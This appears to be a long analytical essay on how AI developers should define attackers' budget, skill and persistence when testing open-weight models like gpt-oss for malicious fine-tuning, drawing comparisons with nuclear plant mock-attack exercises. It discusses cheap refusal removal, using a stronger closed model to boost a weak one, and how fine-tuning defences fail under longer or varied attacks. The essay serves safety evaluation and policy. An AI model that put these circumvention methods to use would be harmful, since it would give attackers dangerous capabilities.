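That researcher has less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. At the November price, $1,000 buys about 340 H100-hours, which is more than enough to remove refusals but very little for serious training. Whether someone else could supply the skill the researcher lacks is a more interesting question.

An attacker with good biological data but no machine-learning knowledge or infrastructure could use a commercial fine-tuning service. The customer provides examples, and the service provides the machines, software and engineering. This is riskier than using a private machine because the service can inspect the data and refuse the job, but it would have little reason to refuse data on ordinary laboratory methods.

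An attacker can also get help from stronger closed models. OpenAI's team used o3 to insert errors into published protocols, a task that would otherwise have required biologists. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a weak open model did far better on harmful biology questions when it had access to a stronger closed model, even when the closed model refused nearly all direct requests.

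OpenAI's comparison did not cover an attacker who uses both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3. It treated the two models as alternatives, and OpenAI was reassured that gpt-oss generally scored lower. For an attacker with both, the relevant score is that of the combination, which could be higher than either model's own. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that combining gpt-oss with other models might have improved its performance, but they didn't test this.

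Developers can restrict access to closed models by improving safeguards or banning accounts, but they can't restrict the use of an open model that helps an attacker with engineering. gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, so anyone who downloaded it in August 2025 could also use it for passable programming help.

AI agents have become much better at machine-learning work since OpenAI assessed gpt-oss. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as High in AI self-improvement, and it had judged gpt-oss to be far from that level. An agent that can set up a training run, find out why it failed and restart it could give a hobbyist much of the machine-learning expertise that OpenAI assumed only for its well-funded attacker. The hobbyist would still need good data on the dangerous subject and money for computing. The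 practical effect probably depends on whether the agent's developer would notice the misuse, which may be hard because fine-tuning a model is a common request.

A lab that assumes its attacker has "technical expertise" should say which AI models the attacker can use, because the assumption that attackers work without AI is already out of date.

#### What real attackers have done so far

Known cases of misuse involve much less effort than any of this. Brown and colleagues cite the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which required only a chatbot account and no engineering.

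If labs relied only on such cases, they would assume an attacker with almost no money or skill. The NRC reasoned similarly when it left out vehicle bombs, but nuclear plants could still add barriers later, whereas a lab can't add protections to a model once it has released the weights. The IAEA's advice to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated therefore applies even more strongly to AI labs than to nuclear regulators.

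"Credible" may come to mean whatever someone can imagine. Public predictions would help prevent this. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., October 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might occur. Labs rarely test their own assumptions about attackers this way.

### Leaving out the strongest actors

The argument for leaving out companies and governments that could train a model as good as gpt-oss is that they have little need for it. This is convincing when applied to those that already have a better model.

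This argument is less convincing for actors who could train a model like gpt-oss but haven't. Downloading gpt-oss saves them about $6 million in computing at current prices, as well as staff, failed runs and time. Firms with money do build on open-weight models. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship and published the result as R1-1776. Even if Perplexity could have built a comparable model itself, it had little reason to, because R1 was free.

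OpenAI's definition of the attacker doesn't rule out a government that couldn't train a model like gpt-oss. Such a government might have almost no AI industry but run a secret weapons programme with decades of laboratory records. Its biological data could be far better than anything OpenAI's team had, so we learn little from the test about what it could do.

The exclusion also doesn't match what OpenAI concluded from the tests. The argument that a strong actor gains little from the release is about marginal risk, but OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss doesn't reach High capability even after robust fine-tuning, which is a claim about absolute risk. If a government or large company could push gpt-oss to High capability, a novice who got hold of the altered version would have a High model, even if its makers had no need of gpt-oss themselves.

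A better rule would exclude only actors that already have a model at least as dangerous in the field under test. What an actor has is easier to establish than what it could build, and doesn't depend on the price of an H100. An excluded actor could still publish an altered gpt-oss, but it could publish its own model just as easily, so releasing gpt-oss adds little risk.

A drawback of the rule is that it brings back some states and companies whose resources no lab could match in a test before release. Unlike the NRC, a lab can't leave such attackers to the military, so it would have to say plainly that its result isn't an upper bound on what they could achieve. Saying so would be more accurate than leaving them out of the definition, though less reassuring.

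### The start-up that means no harm

METR raised the possibility that a biology start-up could do major retraining on gpt-oss and then release the new weights for others to build on. METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, whether they made the model more dangerous deliberately or by accident, so this case was out of scope.

The start-up has several advantages over OpenAI's imagined attacker. It can recruit biologists openly and use its own laboratory records. Its investors may have given it far more than $10 million. It also has a good commercial reason to work on the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's main weakness, explaining why an experiment failed, because a model that can do this would be valuable to any biology company.

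The start-up might leave the refusals in place, but someone else could remove them for a few dollars. That person would have a hobbyist's budget and skill, but also a model that OpenAI's well-funded attacker might have been unable to make. No one in this scenario has both the resources and the bad intentions, so a lab that considers only attackers with both will miss this threat.

Wallace and colleagues recognized part of this, since they mention dangerous capability as a possible by-product of harmless training. But they still assume a single attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and the companies most likely to produce such a by-product may have more resources.

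A start-up that has spent millions retraining a model would often rather sell access than give the model away, so most of these models may never become public. But Perplexity published its version of R1, and university researchers have stronger reasons to publish than companies do. A single release would make a retrained model available to everyone.

A lab can't know in advance what other people will build, but it can partly allow for it. It could train its test model on a wide range of harmless biology, with help from a company that has real laboratory data, and then measure how dangerous the model is once its refusals are gone. This would be expensive and still a guess about the future. The cheaper option, which the IAEA allows governments, is to assume an attacker somewhat stronger than current evidence supports. This seems like the minimum a lab should do for a model that will stay online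 for years.

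## How long and how often should the attacker be assumed to try?

Someone who fails to misuse a downloaded model loses only some computing time and can try again the same day, whereas people who fail in an attack on a nuclear plant rarely get a second attempt because they are usually killed or arrested.

A test needs separate assumptions about how much the attacker trains the model to alter it, how many times the attacker runs the finished model on a task, and how many years after release the attacker keeps working on it with newer tools. OpenAI's description of its attacker specifies none of these, although its team did estimate what extra attempts at a task would achieve.

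### More attempts at the same task

Under the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, even a very small chance of success *p* adds up. With *p* = 0.5%, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 367 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

Evaluators usually report pass@k for a whole set of tasks, though, and when the tasks vary in difficulty, extra attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking challenges half the time, another 40 one time in a hundred, and the remaining 40 never. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 10.4%. If every challenge had that chance of being solved, 12 attempts at each would solve about 73 of them. In the mixed set, 12 attempts solve only about 24, because the extra attempts mostly go to challenges the model rarely or never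 solves. After 367 attempts at each, it has solved about 59, and it can never solve more than 60.

For any mixture of tasks, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the tasks, which is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average *p*. An evaluator who puts the average success rate into the formula will overestimate how many tasks will be solved over many attempts. The evaluator also can't simply extend the early part of the curve, because it gives little information about how many of the unsolved tasks are impossible and how many are just hard.

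#### Where the figure of 367 comes from

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They adjusted the formula to 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α), where α accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts, and fitted this curve to the scores they had. An α of 1 means the attempts are independent, while an α of 0.5 makes 367 attempts equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. They don't report the fitted values of *p* and α.

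They call the estimate naive, and there are good reasons to treat it as rough. The curve approaches 100% as *k* grows, which is right only if every challenge can eventually be solved. If more than a quarter of the professional challenges were hopeless for gpt-oss, no number of attempts would reach 75%. The data may not distinguish hopeless challenges from very hard ones. OpenAI's model card reports 16 runs per challenge, and on a challenge with a 0.5% success rate, the model would fail all 16 about 92% of the time. If the curve was fitted to those runs, the estimate extrapolates to about 23 times as many attempts as OpenAI made.

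The target is also unclear. A caption in the paper puts it at 50% and calls this professional human level, while the text puts it at 75% and says there is no human baseline. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "hundreds of attempts".

#### Who can afford hundreds of attempts

Wallace and colleagues argue that needing this many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unseen on a live system. They accept that a well-resourced attacker working offline, for example one searching open-source code for flaws, may be able to make that many.

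The argument is clearly right about offline work. If each attempt took an hour on one H100, 367 attempts would cost about $1,100 at the November price, and an attacker with 367 H100s could finish in an hour. Nobody else would notice the failures. A test that reports pass@12 for this kind of work assumes, oddly, that the attacker would stop after 12 attempts.

The argument about live systems is weaker than it looks, because the attacker only needs to succeed once before anyone notices. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and, independently, a 1% chance of alerting the defenders. The attacker has only a 2.5% chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed, but about a one in three chance of succeeding before being noticed. Many criminals would accept those odds. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can also make one attempt at each of several hundred companies, so that no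 single victim sees a pattern. And an attacker who knows what software the target runs can rehearse on a copy and use only the approach that worked.

The deterrent is more convincing for an attacker who needs to get into one particular, closely monitored network. A lab that relies on it should say that it assumes this kind of attacker.

Repeated attempts are also useful only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. In a hacking challenge, finding the flag shows that an attempt worked, and a working exploit is easy to recognise. In biology, someone may have to run the experiment, which can take weeks and use up scarce materials. Having the model choose among its own answers helped little in OpenAI's tests. A test should therefore allow far more attempts for finding software flaws than for laboratory advice.

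### More training

Training length is harder to discuss because labs rarely publish it. Wallace and colleagues report that the biology scores rose during their reinforcement learning run, but not how many steps the run took. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the training software processes a small batch of examples.

Researchers who build defences against malicious fine-tuning usually describe the attack more explicitly, since they have to say what their defence survived. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a model's original training data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model that material from scratch. *A Few Steps Further* tested six existing defences against harmful fine-tuning. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which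 prepares a model by exposing it to long simulated attacks. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, added a component that blocks the training signal from harmful examples.

| Study | Models attacked | Attacker's data | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 24,453 documents on threat-related biology | About 10,000 steps |
| *A Few Steps Further* | Four models of 7 to 8 billion weights | 9,000 harmful requests with answers | 3,375 steps |
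| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* | 1.5 billion weights in the main tests, also 4 and 8 billion | 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful | 2,000 steps |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion weights | About 100 harmful examples | One processor with 80 GB of memory |

The step counts aren't directly comparable because the batches differ in size. O'Brien and colleagues' attack processed about 160,000 passages of text, the attack in *A Few Steps Further* processed 27,000 request-and-answer pairs, and the attack on PATCHER processed 8,000 examples, about 1,600 of them harmful. An attacker specification that gives a number of steps should also give the batch size and the number of distinct examples.

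#### When the model never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

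They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out, and used questions on harmless but related knowledge to measure what the models had learned. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the attack. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

This is an improvement, but the attack was still small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at the November price of the older H100. Fine-tuning a model the size of gpt-oss-120b would cost more per step, but an attacker with a seven-figure budget could still run far more than 10,000 steps.

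In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They expect good training data to be the harder constraint. The project that produced their attack documents, along with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000, and those documents are fairly harmless. Dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

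If they are right, the number of training steps is a poor measure of an attacker's persistence in biology. An attacker who spends six months collecting better documents should count as more persistent than one who spends six months training on the same documents.

An attacker could also get around their filtering without extra training, because the filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding another defence stopped this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out in the 2025 version that a model adds less when a person could find the same documents by searching. This is a fair point for a single fact, but a weaker one for a task that involves combining many documents.

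#### When the defence only has to outlast a refusal

The defences in *A Few Steps Further* mostly protect a model's refusals, and they did much worse. The study ran the same attack 72 times, covering every combination of four models, six defences and three training speeds. The model ended every run more harmful than it was at release, with harmfulness rising by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

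The study attributes this to how developers build such defences. Each protects the model against small changes to its weights, or against a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection after release. An attacker who keeps training eventually moves the weights outside the protected region. Because the defender has to choose a training budget before release, an attacker can later choose a larger one.

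More training didn't always give the attacker a better model. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout training, although the defended model was much less capable than the undefended version from the start. On another model with the same defence, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A sensible attacker would save copies during training and keep the best one, so a tester should report the attacker's best result in the run as well as the last.

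Each run used a single random seed and the same 9,000 examples, so the study tests the effect of training for longer more than the effect of trying different seeds or data. It also can't show that VAA would protect Zephyr against a longer attack.

#### Preparing for a longer attack

PATCHER tries to close the gap by simulating more of the attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 300 steps to make it harmful and records the change in its weights. It then trains the original model to give safe answers even when that change is added to its weights. Reusing each recorded change for 1,000 defensive steps reduces the computation needed.

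After the 2,000-step attack, the 1.5-billion-weight model with PATCHER gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for the same model with ordinary safety training. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the figures were 56.4% and 90.7%. PATCHER helped considerably, but Llama 3 still complied with more than half of the requests, so it is not safe to treat as protected.

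Simulating 50 steps gave little protection, and the benefit grew quickly up to 300 steps before levelling off. The mathematics suggests why a defender can't keep up indefinitely. Let *T*_attack be the number of steps the attacker takes and *T*_sim the number the defender simulates. For small steps, the relative error in the defender's training signal is at most approximately

η [*M*₁ *T*_attack + *M*₂ *G* (*T*_attack − *T*_sim)]

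where η is the size of each step, *M*₁ and *M*₂ limit how sharply the attacker's and defender's training signals can change, and *G* limits how strong the attacker's signal can be relative to the defender's. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term. The first term keeps growing with the length of the real attack, whatever the defender does. This is only a ceiling on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens as the attacker persists.

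For the PATCHER defence too, varying the attack seems to matter more than repeating it. In the experiments, extra training steps on the same examples didn't close the gap between PATCHER and ordinary safety training. A larger set of examples weakened PATCHER more, as did some other training settings. When the attacker used a dataset unlike the simulated one, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench rose to 71.4%, close to the 76.1% for ordinary safety training.

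#### A defence for a small attacker

Huang and colleagues report the clearest result of the four. With the defence, the attack success rate was the same after harmful fine-tuning as before, between 1% and 7%, in all six combinations of model and dataset. Without it, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset rose from 1% to 74%.

Huang and colleagues restrict the attacker to a single processor and about 100 harmful examples, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' attacker used about 245 times as many documents. In two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the defender had used to build the defence. Huang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't easily remove the protective component, but an attacker with ordinary open weights can. They acknowledge these limits, and they found that large enough updates could breach the defence once a few unfamiliar harmful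 examples got past it.

They exclude stronger attackers on the grounds that someone with far more resources could train or heavily adapt a separate harmful model instead. This isn't very convincing, because a great many attackers can get more than 100 examples and one processor but can't build a good model. Their result is useful as evidence about hobbyists, but it shows very little about other attackers.

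#### When can a tester stop?

*A Few Steps Further* adopts a check from earlier research by Carlini and colleagues on attacks against AI systems, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short to show the limit of what an attacker could achieve. Carlini and colleagues also observed that few realistic attackers can run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000.

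A lab could apply the same check to its own malicious fine-tuning by doubling the training. If the score still rises, the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A flat score is good evidence that more of the same training wouldn't help, but different data or tools still might. For example, the flat score on 264 puzzles in OpenAI's cybersecurity run doesn't show what the model would have learned from realistic practice networks.

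### More years

Released weights don't change, but what people can do with them does, as training methods, scaffolds, data and AI assistants improve.

To set a time horizon, a lab would ideally know how fast the best achievable score on a fixed set of weights rises at a fixed cost. The four defence studies don't measure this, because each used the methods available when its researchers ran it. Other trends are poor substitutes:

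- Hardware prices don't fall steadily, as the rise in H100 rents earlier in 2026 showed.
- Removing refusals has become cheaper, but the published figures don't give a rate because they come from models of very different sizes.
- O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. This measures how fast new models appear, not how much more people extract from old ones.

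OpenAI could measure the rate directly by repeating its tests on the gpt-oss weights, which have been public and unchanged since August 2025, with the same budget and the tools of late 2026. The difference between the scores would give a first estimate of how much a year of better tools raises them. Repeating the tests every 12 to 18 months, the interval the IAEA suggests for reviewing a design basis threat, would show whether the rate is stable. The results would come too late for the gpt-oss release, but they would help with the next one.

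#### Turning years into a safety margin

Until someone measures the rate, a lab can at least state what it assumes. If the cost of reaching a given score halves every *h* years, then after *H* years a fixed budget buys 2^(*H*/*h*) times as much. The rates below are illustrations:

| Cost halves every | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
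| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |

A lab that assumed the cost of an attack halves every year could cover three years by testing with eight times the attacker's budget. If the attacker has $5 million, the test would need $40 million, which is a lot for one test. No one could cover five years at the fastest rate.

A cheaper method is to require a gap between the test score and the score the lab considers dangerous. If the lab finds that each doubling of effort adds *s* points, the gap should be at least *s* × *H*/*h* points, where *H* is the period the lab wants to cover and *h* is the time costs take to halve. For example, if each doubling adds three points, costs halve every year and the lab wants to cover three years, the gap is nine points. A model would then have to score no more than 41% if the lab considers 50% dangerous. The lab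 should also widen the gap to allow for noise, since Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide.

This margin covers steady improvement but not a new kind of tool. A lab that had measured only the effect of longer training on gpt-oss would have set its margin too low, because it would have missed the gain in biology from adding a web browser. The margin is therefore a minimum, and a lab that can't meet it has little basis for saying its model will stay below the line.

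#### How far ahead to look

The right time horizon depends on what the lab claims. If it claims only that the release adds little to what attackers already have, a year or two may be enough, because by then most attackers will probably start from a newer open model. If it claims that the model itself isn't dangerous, there is no natural end date, and the lab should state one, such as "we expect this result to hold until the end of 2028", so that others can check the prediction.

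However, attackers won't always switch to newer models. If developers start filtering dangerous biology out of their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, an older unfiltered model could remain the best starting point for an attacker interested in biology. The better later releases resist tampering, the longer testers need to assume attackers will keep working on earlier ones.

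## Who should play the attacker, and who should check the test?

Once a lab has defined its attacker's budget, skill and persistence, it has to decide who will play the attacker. OpenAI played the attacker itself when it tested gpt-oss, even though a successful attack could have stopped it from releasing the model. The US nuclear industry has a similar conflict of interest, because it supplies the people who pretend to attack its plants.

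### How a mock attack works

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment they would have to destroy to cause a release of radiation. According to GAO, an inspection in 2006 typically included three attacks over three days. The attackers were limited to the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. The NRC had recently approved tougher attacks, but only for plants that volunteered after clearly defeating the first two.

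The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how inspectors prepare. They walk around the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at the site's weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command.

*Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012), a report for Congress, describes mock attacks in which the guards know the hours within which the attack will come but not the attackers' plan. Both sides fire blanks and laser bursts, while a separate squad protects the plant.

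The NRC used to test each plant about once every eight years. It moved to a three-year cycle in late 2004, and Congress made that a legal minimum in 2005.

### What GAO saw at the exercises

GAO staff watched three inspections at two sites. At one site, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them on the way. Faulty laser equipment caused some of the confusion, and so did the referees, some of whom were volunteers from the plant's staff with no security background. GAO called the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". The owner spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant passed a repeat inspection.

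In two exercises, the guards left positions covering a hole in the perimeter once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allows, even though real attackers could have brought more. A developer that knows how long a test attack will last can make the same mistake by building a defence that survives 2,000 training steps and fails soon afterwards.

GAO also found that information about the planned attacks could leak. Before one exercise, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would choose that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking their positions. Many people had access to the scenarios after signing nondisclosure forms, and the attacks usually began soon after the agreed time window opened. GAO didn't establish that any guard had used this information, but it questioned whether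 such exercises were a true test. The NRC revised its procedures for the safety walks.

The exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant that stopped them at the fence never had to show that its inner defences worked. Even the industry's trade group, NEI, thought it would be more useful to let the attackers continue. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in its cyber range tests. Besides the runs with hints, it did some runs where it gave the model part of the solution code, so that failing at an early step didn't hide what the model could do at later ones.

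### How the industry came to supply the attackers

The NRC once supplied the mock attackers itself. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the agency, recounts that by 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that the attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 (47%). The owners had strengthened security before the tests, so the plants would presumably have done worse on an ordinary day.

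The industry pushed the NRC to end the programme, and the agency did so that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and other staff supported him. The NRC reinstated the programme after the dissenters went to the press.

NEI then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was on course to accept the proposal until the attacks of 11 September 2001 made weakening security politically unattractive.

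The programme that started in 2004 was a compromise: the NRC kept control of the scenarios, while the industry provided a standing team of attackers made up of guards from many plants. The industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded many of those plants, to manage the team. Holt and Andrews report that GAO told Congress this choice raised questions about the team's independence, and noted that the Department of Energy had accused Wackenhut of cheating in earlier exercises.

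Congress responded in 2005 by requiring the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results, but let the agency decide what was necessary. The NRC doesn't let guards on the team attack the plants where they work, which should stop them from going easy on close colleagues. However, they still come from an industry that looks better when plants pass.

### Fewer failures, and less independent tests

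| Period | What the mock attackers achieved |
|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | Succeeded at 27 of 57 plants |
| 2004 to 2010 | Destroyed 10 complete target sets in 136 inspections |
| 2025 | 2 of 33 exercises ineffective, 1 marginal |

An exercise is ineffective if the plant fails to show that its defence works, and marginal if the guards lose part of the target set but not all of it. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, an average of one a year.

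Lyman agrees that plants have improved a lot since the 1990s, though he puts the failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year. The improvement is more impressive because the NRC strengthened the design basis threat in 2003. But the attackers changed too, from a team the NRC supplied to one the industry supplied, so we can't tell from the failure rates alone how much of the drop is due to better guards.

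Plants that fail also face fairly mild formal consequences. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 has led to a finding of "very low" security significance, although the plant still had to correct the problem.

In February 2026, the agency's staff proposed removing even that finding. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argues that simulations and time-outs can distort the result, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" encourage a win-or-lose attitude and disputes over scenarios. This is reasonable, since people are more honest about weaknesses when admitting them has few consequences. But without the labels, the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal results, and outsiders couldn't calculate a failure rate.

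The staff also proposed letting plant operators write the scenarios. The NRC would choose the target sets, the direction of attack and the elements of the design basis threat to test, and approve the finished plan. The staff estimated that the change would cut its work on the scenarios from 96 hours to 32. That saves 64 hours per plant every three years, which seems very little in exchange for letting plants help design their own test. The staff acknowledged that the change could raise concerns about independence and make the scenarios uneven in quality.

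The industry is also developing a scoring system, which the NRC will review, to cap how much of the design basis threat the attackers can use at once. The staff warned that this could create a "perception" that exercises don't test the full threat. They would in fact not test it, because a capped attack is weaker than the one plants must officially be able to withstand. The staff argue that the cap would keep scenarios realistic, and the Department of Energy already uses a similar system.

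The commissioners' April decision to let operators run the exercises went further than NRC staff had asked. After the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC will observe only one exercise. The staff had recommended two, Nuclear News reported, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow route into the plant. The staff must present a transition plan by June 2028.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the overhaul as keeping the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources. Lyman calls the switch to observation "legally dubious". Under the 2005 law, the NRC "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. The NRC could argue that watching an operator's exercise is part of conducting an evaluation, but Orrik objected to a similar arrangement before 2001.

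### The outside review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session. The review came before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss, so the reviewers could still change the attack.

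The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, created TroubleshootingBench, updated an old virology test, and tried better scaffolds.

OpenAI also explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations:

- It didn't apply best-of-N scaffolding, which has the model make several attempts and keeps the best, to every test. It had tried this in some places and expected little further gain.
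- It kept ProtocolQA as part of its danger threshold. A reviewer had wanted to drop it as an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting, but OpenAI said no other test gave the same safety signal.
- It didn't calculate how well a closed model would score if an open one answered the questions the closed one refused. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the result would reveal little.

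The last of these is the least convincing, because an attacker could use gpt-oss for the requests that a closed model refuses. OpenAI's answer suggests that its questions were too harmless to measure this, which is a reason to find better ones.

#### What METR asked for

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It considers five of the six implemented:

- OpenAI checked the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.
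- It trained the model on data more like ProtocolQA.
- It showed how scores change with more attempts, though only for one test.
- It described the resources of its assumed attacker.
- It reported scores for a version with only the refusals removed, which helps to separate refusal from inability.

The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability, and METR considers this only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it makes such decisions through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

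OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If beating experts on three tests were enough for a High rating, o3 would already have qualified, and the comparison with o3 would not have reassured anyone about gpt-oss. Registering a threshold in advance is supposed to stop a developer from moving it after seeing the scores, but outsiders can't check this if they never see the threshold, which is a serious gap. METR suggests that developers could at least share concrete thresholds with reviewers before testing begins.

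#### Counts that don't match

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8. OpenAI's model card gives no separate figure for METR's recommendations.

The totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But METR marked six as urgent and OpenAI counts 12 urgent ones in all, which would leave six urgent recommendations among the other five. Someone must have merged or split some recommendations. The discrepancy is small, but it makes "half of the recommendations" a poor measure of how well OpenAI responded.

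By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out more of the model's capabilities, but only two of the six for additional tests.

#### The limits on the review

OpenAI told reviewers that recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days with data it could obtain. A deadline makes sense shortly before a release, but this one ruled out any improvement that takes longer, such as commissioning a large set of expert-written biology problems, and an attacker has no such deadline.

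METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers in the criteria for High capability. The agreement therefore kept readers from learning more about the question METR thought OpenAI had left open.

METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI's method improved, but it isn't an independent finding that gpt-oss was safe. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights or whether OpenAI's thresholds were justified.

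### Three ways to divide the work

The nuclear exercises and the gpt-oss test divided the main jobs differently:

| | Designs the attack | Plays the attacker | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, up to 1998 | NRC | NRC's team | NRC |
| Nuclear plants, 2004 to 2025 | NRC | Guards from the industry | NRC |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, after outside advice | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some tests by SecureBio |

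#### The developer attacks, and outsiders review the method

This is what OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI also leaves this testing to the developer.

The best argument for having the developer play the attacker is that few outside testers could match its training software and private data. Testing in-house is also quick and fairly cheap, and the dangerous version of the model never has to leave the company.

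The main problem is that a weak attack is hard to tell from a safe model. A half-hearted fine-tuning run would produce a low score, as would a thorough run on a safe model. Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can see when a mock attacker is just standing around. Even sincere testers may stop looking once the score is reassuring. Reviewers can suggest methods the developer overlooked, but they can't try them.

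An AI developer also has more reason than a nuclear plant's operator to want mock attackers to lose. If the attack succeeds, the operator has to improve the plant's defences, but the developer may have to cancel a product.

#### Independent testers get the weights

An outside team could do the fine-tuning itself before release. It would bring different data and ideas, and its reputation would suffer if someone else later found an obvious attack it had missed. An outside team would have been especially useful in cybersecurity, where OpenAI admitted that its own data and scaffolds were limited.

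Secrecy is a weaker objection to outside testing for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. A leak of the weights would still matter if the tests led the developer to cancel the release, and the fine-tuned version would need protection either way. The developer has a better reason to keep its training software secret, which it could do by letting the outside team work on its premises or by running training jobs for the team.

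Without such access, outsiders might do worse than the developer, and their low score would prove little. They could avoid starting from scratch if the developer gave them its own fine-tuned version as well as the original weights. OpenAI did part of this by having SecureBio test a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already fine-tuned.

Cost is an obstacle, but the amount is not unreasonable. Matching the attacker OpenAI described would take at least $1 million in computing, plus salaries. One nuclear plant spent about $37 million after a bad inspection. But if the developer pays, testers may worry about whether they will be hired again, and Wackenhut's role shows that business ties can damage trust in a test even when the testers behave well.

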